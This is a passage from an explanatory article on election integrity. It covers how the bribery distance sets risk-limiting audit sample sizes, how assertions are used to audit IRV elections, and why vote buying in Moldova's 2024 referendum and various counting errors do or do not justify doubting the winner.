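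Comparing the number of affected votes with the bribery distance is therefore only one legal test. The Australian courts applied it when they asked whether the lost votes could have changed the result. North Carolina's board treated deliberate fraud as a reason for a new election, without proof that the fraud had decided the result.

### How many ballots an audit must check

In all three elections, officials already knew that something was wrong. A risk-limiting audit checks for errors that nobody has noticed by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's records. If the reported winner actually lost, an audit with a risk limit of 5% has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct the result. This does not mean that a reported winner who passes the audit has a 95% probability of having won, because that probability also depends on how common wrong results are.

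The bribery distance determines how many ballots to check. Suppose there are $N$ paper ballots, the machine has a separate record for each, and changing the winner takes $M$ ballots. If the paper ballots would give a different winner, at least $M$ records must be wrong. A ballot drawn at random then matches its record with a probability of at most $1 - M/N$, and $n$ ballots all match with a probability of at most

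$$\left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^n.$$

For this to be no larger than the risk limit $\alpha$, the sample needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1 - M/N)} \approx \frac{N}{M}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

ballots. At a 5% risk limit, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3, so an audit that finds no errors can stop after roughly $3N/M$ ballots. Halving the distance doubles the work.

Aspen's 2009 council election had 2,544 ballots, a last-round margin of 162 and a bribery distance of 35.

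| Number used for $M$ | Share of ballots | Ballots to check at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 162 (last-round margin) | 6.4% | 46 |
| 35 (bribery distance) | 1.4% | 217 |

An auditor who relied on the final round would check 46 ballots. But if 35 wrong records had changed the winner, a sample of 46 would include none of them 53% of the time, which is more than ten times the audit's stated risk of 5%.

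Underestimating $M$ makes auditors check more ballots than necessary, but the risk limit still holds. They can therefore use a lower bound on the distance when that is all they have, as in many STV elections.

An audit also has to allow for occasional harmless mistakes. The method Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark set out in 2012 starts with a sample about 4% larger and extends it when errors turn up. In a plurality election with Aspen's number of ballots and a distance of 35, it would start with 227 ballots. Finding a blank ballot that the machine had recorded as a vote for the winner would add about 50 more. Finding a vote for the runner-up recorded as one for the winner would add about 250, because that error overstates the lead by two votes and is much stronger evidence that something is wrong. If errors keep appearing, the audit becomes a full hand count.

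Some voting systems don't keep a record that officials can match to each paper ballot. Auditors can then only check whether a sample of votes favours the reported winner, as in an opinion poll, and the sample they need grows with the square of $N/M$. In a two-candidate plurality race with 2,544 ballots, they would need to sample about 370 ballots for a distance of 162. For a distance of 35, the formula gives nearly 8,000 ballots, which is more than were cast, so the auditors would have to count them all.

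### Auditing IRV without the exact distance

Current audits of IRV elections test a list of simpler statements, called assertions, that together imply the reported winner won. They don't need the bribery distance, which can be hard to compute. San Francisco's pilot audit used this approach. For the 86-ballot election with three changed ballots from the IRV section, four assertions are enough to prove that A won.

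| Assertion | Votes | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| A has more first places than there are ballots ranking B above A | 40 to 26 | 14 |
| A has more first places than there are ballots ranking D above A | 40 to 5 | 35 |
| With all four candidates left, B has more votes than D | 21 to 5 | 16 |
| With only D gone, B has more votes than C | 26 to 20 | 6 |

The first assertion means that A can't be eliminated while B is still in the count, because A always has at least 40 votes and B never has more than 26. The second means the same for A and D. So C is the only candidate who could beat A, and only if B and D were both eliminated before A. The third assertion rules out B being eliminated first, so D would have to be. A, B and C would then remain, with B ahead of C according to the fourth assertion. Since B can't be last and A can't be eliminated while B remains, C is eliminated and A wins.

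Each assertion compares two totals, so auditors can test it as if it were a two-candidate election. If A had not really won, at least one of the four assertions would be false. The chance of wrongly confirming that false assertion is at most the risk limit, so auditors don't need a stricter limit for each assertion when they test several. They can use the same sampled ballots to test all four.

The assertion with the smallest lead usually determines the sample size. Here it is the comparison between B and C, which is also the one a briber would target. Changing one ballot can reduce a lead by at most two, so all four assertions remain true after any two changes, and the bribery distance must be at least 3. The distance in this election is exactly 3, but in others the assertions may give a lower bound that is below the true distance, and the audit will then sample more ballots than it needs.

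### What the paper can prove

Colorado has run risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017, and Rhode Island also requires them by law. Georgia used one to check the Republican race for US senator and the Democratic race for lieutenant governor in its June 2026 primary runoff. Officials across all 159 counties counted 401 batches by hand, and their counts agreed with the machine counts on more than 99.99% of votes (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). In the state's 2024 audit, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy*). The office attributes most of the differences to mistakes by the people counting, which is plausible given Wisconsin's experience with hand counts.

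Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential election became a hand count of all of the roughly five million ballots because the race was so close, according to the state's Secretary of State. By the formula above, comparing individual ballots with their records would have required checking only about 2,500 ballots at a 5% risk limit. Sampling without such records would have required about a million.

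State officials presented that hand count, together with a machine recount, as proof that the reported result was accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, disputes this because no audit or recount can limit the risk of a wrong result unless the paper ballots are a trustworthy record of the votes. Many Georgians vote on a touchscreen that prints their ballot. If the machine prints the wrong choice and the voter doesn't notice, a hand count will repeat the error. Stark is questioning the strength of the evidence, not claiming that Biden lost the state.

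Illegal handling of ballots creates the same problem. In North Carolina, a perfect match between the paper and the machine count would not have exposed ballots that Dowless's workers had filled in or that never arrived. Auditors also have to check who had custody of the ballots and whether the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. Officials in Western Australia discovered that ballot papers were missing because they looked for them.

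According to the MIT Election Lab (2023), few studies have examined whether audits increase voters' confidence, and there is not yet strong evidence that they do.

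## Does a small number of bribes justify doubting the winner?

A small bribery distance can look like a reason to distrust an election result. Spelled out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing a few votes would alter the result.
2. That many changes, of the kind needed, are reasonably likely to have happened.
3. The changes tended to hurt the true winner or help a false one.
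4. So people should be less confident that the declared winner really won.

A small bribery distance means only that changing a few votes would be enough to change the winner. Whether that justifies doubting the winner depends on how votes actually go wrong, which nobody can work out from the list of votes alone.

### When one vote could change the government

Suppose two parties contest a parliament of 101 districts with 1,001 voters each. Party A wins 51 seats and party B wins 50. A wins one of its seats by 501 votes to 500, and in every other district the winner has 600 votes and the loser 401. The bribery distance is 1, because one voter switching from A to B in the close district would give B the majority.

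Only 501 of the 101,101 voters could do this, so if a randomly chosen voter switched sides, the chance of a change of government would be about one in 200. If the whole country were a single district with the same totals, 50,551 votes to 50,550, the distance would also be 1, but a random switch would change the result half the time.

A single random change hardly threatens A's majority, but errors rarely come one at a time. Suppose the machines have a 0.2% chance of recording any ballot for the wrong party, which is close to the error rate in Wisconsin's 2011 count. They would then misread about 200 ballots across the country, including two in the close district, and B would win the election 35% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, B would win 44% of the time.

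### What vote buyers can achieve

In Faliszewski and colleagues' model, the briber knows how everyone would vote and what each voter charges, and every bribed voter votes as told. Real vote buyers have to guess these things. In the 100-voter plurality election, where *a* has 51 votes, *b* has 39 and *c* has 10, the model's briber can produce a tie by paying six of *a*'s supporters to vote for *b*. A buyer who can't tell the voters apart wastes money on people who already support *b*, and needs about 11 payments on average. If only one in four paid voters votes as told, the buyer needs about 43.

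Moldova's 2024 referendum on adding the goal of European Union membership to its constitution was a close contest with large-scale vote buying. ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports in *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025) that 749,719 people voted "yes" and 739,155 voted "no". If 5,282 "yes" voters had voted "no", the vote would have tied and the amendment would have failed.

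Moldovan police alleged that a network linked to Russia had paid more than 80,000 people between €41 and €77 each to vote as instructed. At those prices, an all-knowing briber could have defeated the amendment for between €217,000 and €407,000. The amendment passed even though the authorities estimated that the network had paid out $39 million through one Russian bank in two months. Some of that money probably paid for other things, since the network also had more than 50,000 activists and was trying to influence the presidential election held on the same day.

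Estimates of the scheme's size vary widely. In its preliminary statement, the International Republican Institute, a US organisation that observes elections, put the number of people allegedly paid at up to 130,000. Euronews (2024) quoted talk of about 300,000. Nobody knows how many of those paid would have voted "no" anyway. If the scheme paid 80,000 people, changing the choice of one in 15 would have been enough to change 5,282 votes.

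Vote buying often fails elsewhere too. In *Offering cash for votes is quite common throughout history* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), the political scientist Kenneth Greene reports that politicians in at least 73 countries have offered money or goods for votes in recent decades. He found that these attempts had no detectable influence on average across 57 elections in ten countries. Elon Musk handed out million-dollar cheques to voters in Wisconsin's 2025 state supreme court election, and the candidate he supported lost, according to Fortune (2026).

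Greene explains that committed supporters of another party tend to resent being offered a bribe. Voters with weaker loyalties are easier to persuade, but ordinary campaigning also moves them, so brokers often pay people who would have voted for the party anyway or offer too little to change a vote. Voters who trust the secret ballot can also take the money and vote as they like, and they trust it more when they see poll watchers from an opposing party. A close race gives a party more reason to buy votes, but if Greene is right, strong opponents also make vote buying less effective.

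Paying supporters to turn out may work better than paying opponents to switch. Greene's *The Machine Works* (2025) pooled 41 estimates, nearly all from surveys, and found that offers raised a person's chance of voting by 1.5 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. But most of the surveys asked only whether people had received an offer, not what it was for. Parties also pay opponents to stay at home, so the average combines two opposite effects. When Greene measured turnout buying separately in Mexico, it appeared highly effective. It still requires twice as many people as getting opponents to switch. In Moldova, a tie would have taken 10,564 extra "no" voters.

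Buyers can get some compliance without seeing anyone's ballot. In a survey experiment in Mexico, Ascencio and Chang found that a gift from a candidate makes voters less sure that their vote is secret, which gives them a reason to vote as agreed (*Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, 2024). *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* describes a model in which a broker pays a small group again only if the candidate's total there reaches a set level. This works if officials publish results for small groups of voters. Secrecy can also fail. On the day of Moldova's referendum, the layout or cameras left ballot secrecy unprotected at 7% of the polling stations that ODIHR's mission observed, and police reported 32 cases of voters photographing their ballots.

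Field experiments suggest that money changes some votes. *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente, 2014) found that a campaign against vote buying in São Tomé and Príncipe reduced the influence of money, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent. The money had apparently been bringing people to the polls and helping challengers. In Uganda, by contrast, Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) studied a campaign that did not reduce vote buying but won challengers some votes in the short run.

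In the Philippines, Hicken and colleagues asked voters to promise not to sell their votes. According to *Temptation in Vote-Selling*, this reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points in the election where payments were smallest. A promise to take the money but "vote your conscience" was significantly less effective, so accepting a payment probably sways some people who expect to ignore it.

Vote buyers can therefore reach far more people than a small bribery distance requires, but the number of people they pay is a poor estimate of the number of votes they change. Recounts can't identify the changed votes, because a bought ballot looks like any other.

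### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose officials misread $e$ ballots in a contest between two candidates, and each error moves a vote from one candidate to the other. Errors that help the declared winner and errors that hurt cancel each other out. If the recorded votes have a bribery distance of $M$, the declared winner didn't really win only if the helpful errors outnumber the harmful ones by at least $M$. Their share of all the errors must then be at least

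$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{M}{e}\right).$$

If officials in Moldova had misread 0.5% of the valid votes, or 7,444 ballots, more than 85% of the errors would have had to favour "yes" to change the result. Random errors would typically leave an imbalance of about 86 ballots, far short of the 5,282 needed. A larger number of errors could have changed the result while being less one-sided. With 80,000 errors, just over 53% favouring "yes" would have been enough.

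Some faults consistently favor one candidate. The software bugs and memory-altering devices that Xia lists as causes of miscounts could affect one candidate's votes more than another's, as could a clerk who leaves out a whole town. In the 101-seat parliament, a fault that affects only A's ballots is much more likely to change the winner than one that affects both parties' ballots equally.

| Chance of misreading each affected ballot | B wins if the fault affects both parties | B wins if it affects only A |
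|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 35% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% | 99% |

Organised vote buying is usually one-sided too, but it doesn't always favour the winner. In Moldova, the alleged bribes were for "no" votes, so removing their effect would have increased the lead for "yes". The allegations are a reason to worry about the referendum, but not to suspect that "no" won. ODIHR also criticised the government for a large publicity campaign that promoted the benefits of EU membership without explaining both options objectively. The campaign may have helped "yes", but its effect is harder to express as a number of votes.

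A large bribery distance doesn't protect against systematic tampering, because officials calculate the distance from the recorded votes. For example, a program could move some of *a*'s votes to *b* in an election that *a* really won by 520,000 votes to 480,000.

| Share of *a*'s votes moved | Recorded votes for *a* | Recorded votes for *b* | Bribery distance for *b*'s false win |
|---|---|---|---|
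| 5% | 494,000 | 506,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 468,000 | 532,000 | 32,000 |

More severe tampering makes the false winner look safer. If the paper ballots are trustworthy, comparing a random sample of them with their electronic records would still probably expose the tampering. In the 10% case, a sample of 93 ballots would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong record.

### A wrong count, a change of mind and a weak mandate

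Boehmer and colleagues open their 2022 paper with several reasons to care about close elections, including misrecorded votes, voters who may change their minds, and the winner's legitimacy. Each reason supports a different conclusion, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The argument in premises is about whether the declared winner really won. Doubt about that can be justified when the lead is tiny, since recounts reversed three of the 15 American statewide results with leads of 0.1% or less. Before a recount, someone with no other information might therefore give the declared winner of such a race very roughly an 80% chance of having won. A careful recount of reliable paper ballots should remove most of the doubt, but the bribery distance may be just as small afterwards, so the distance alone can't measure how confident people should be in the result.

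Voters might also choose differently soon after a close election. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that a winner's robustness could indicate how likely the result is to reflect public opinion some time later. This use is reasonable because a small shift in opinion is enough to reverse a small lead. But a later shift doesn't make the original result wrong. An election records what people chose on a particular day, and fixed terms exist partly so that governments don't have to change whenever opinion does.

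The bribery distance is also a limited guide to what would happen in a second vote, because different people may take part. Turnout was 50.7% in Moldova's referendum and 54.3% in the presidential run-off two weeks later, an increase of at least 100,000 voters, or about 20 times the referendum's bribery distance. The question on the ballot was different, so these figures don't show how a second referendum would have gone, but they do show that the number of voters can change within weeks by much more than a small bribery distance.

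A narrow winner may also have a weak mandate, meaning little claim to broad public support. When two candidates finish almost level, nearly half the voters wanted the other one, and the winner has good reason to consider their views. After winning Moldova's presidential run-off, Maia Sandu appealed to people who had voted against her and called for unity.

On the other hand, a valid one-vote win brings the same office, powers and term as a landslide, under rules that both sides knew before anyone voted. Treating a narrow winner as only partly elected would give the losers influence that the rules don't give them. If a decision needs broader support, lawmakers can require a larger majority in advance. Both positions can be right, because a winner can have full legal authority and still be wise to compromise.

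The bribery distance is a poor measure of a mandate. Suppose one plurality winner has 30% of the vote and seven rivals have 10% each, while another winner beats a single opponent by 51% to 49%. Unseating the first winner requires changing 10% of the votes and unseating the second only 1%, even though 70% of voters chose someone other than the first winner.

Apart from any changed votes, the result of Moldova's referendum depended on how the law treated invalid ballots. "Yes" had 50.35% of the valid votes but only 48.96% of all ballots cast, including invalid ones. The electoral code required a majority of those who "participated". The Constitutional Court decided that only valid votes counted and confirmed the result, but two dissenting judges argued that neither side had the required majority.

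### Figures to publish together

An election report could give the bribery distance alongside other figures that help readers judge it. The table uses Moldova's referendum as an example.

| Figure | Value | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 10,564 votes (0.71% of valid votes) | How many extra "no" votes would have produced a tie |
| Bribery distance | 5,282 votes (0.35%) | How many "yes" voters would have had to vote "no" |
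| Ballots handed out but not found in the boxes | 872 | Whether missing ballots could have changed the result |
| Ballots rejected as invalid | 42,518 | Whether disputes over validity could have changed it |
| Chance of the same result if officials had misread 0.5% of valid votes at random | Almost 100% | Whether ordinary counting errors are a serious threat |
| Winning side's share of all ballots cast | 48.96% | How many of the people who took part supported the result |

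The 872 missing ballots could not have overturned the lead of 10,564 votes even if every one was a "no" vote. The 42,518 rejected ballots could have, and ODIHR's observers saw some polling stations apply the rules on validity wrongly or inconsistently. But even if every rejected ballot had been valid, about 62% of them would have had to be "no" votes to produce a tie, so their number alone does not make the lead meaningless.

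The report should also state whether the distance counts a tie as a change and whether it is exact or a lower bound. In instant-runoff elections, the distance should appear next to the last-round margin, since the two can differ as much as they did in Balmain. When the report gives the chance of the same result, it should state the error rate used and warn that the calculation assumes independent errors, because faults that favor one candidate can be far more damaging. For those faults, the most useful information is how many paper ballots officials compared with the records, how many differences they found, which candidate each difference helped, and who had custody of the ballots.
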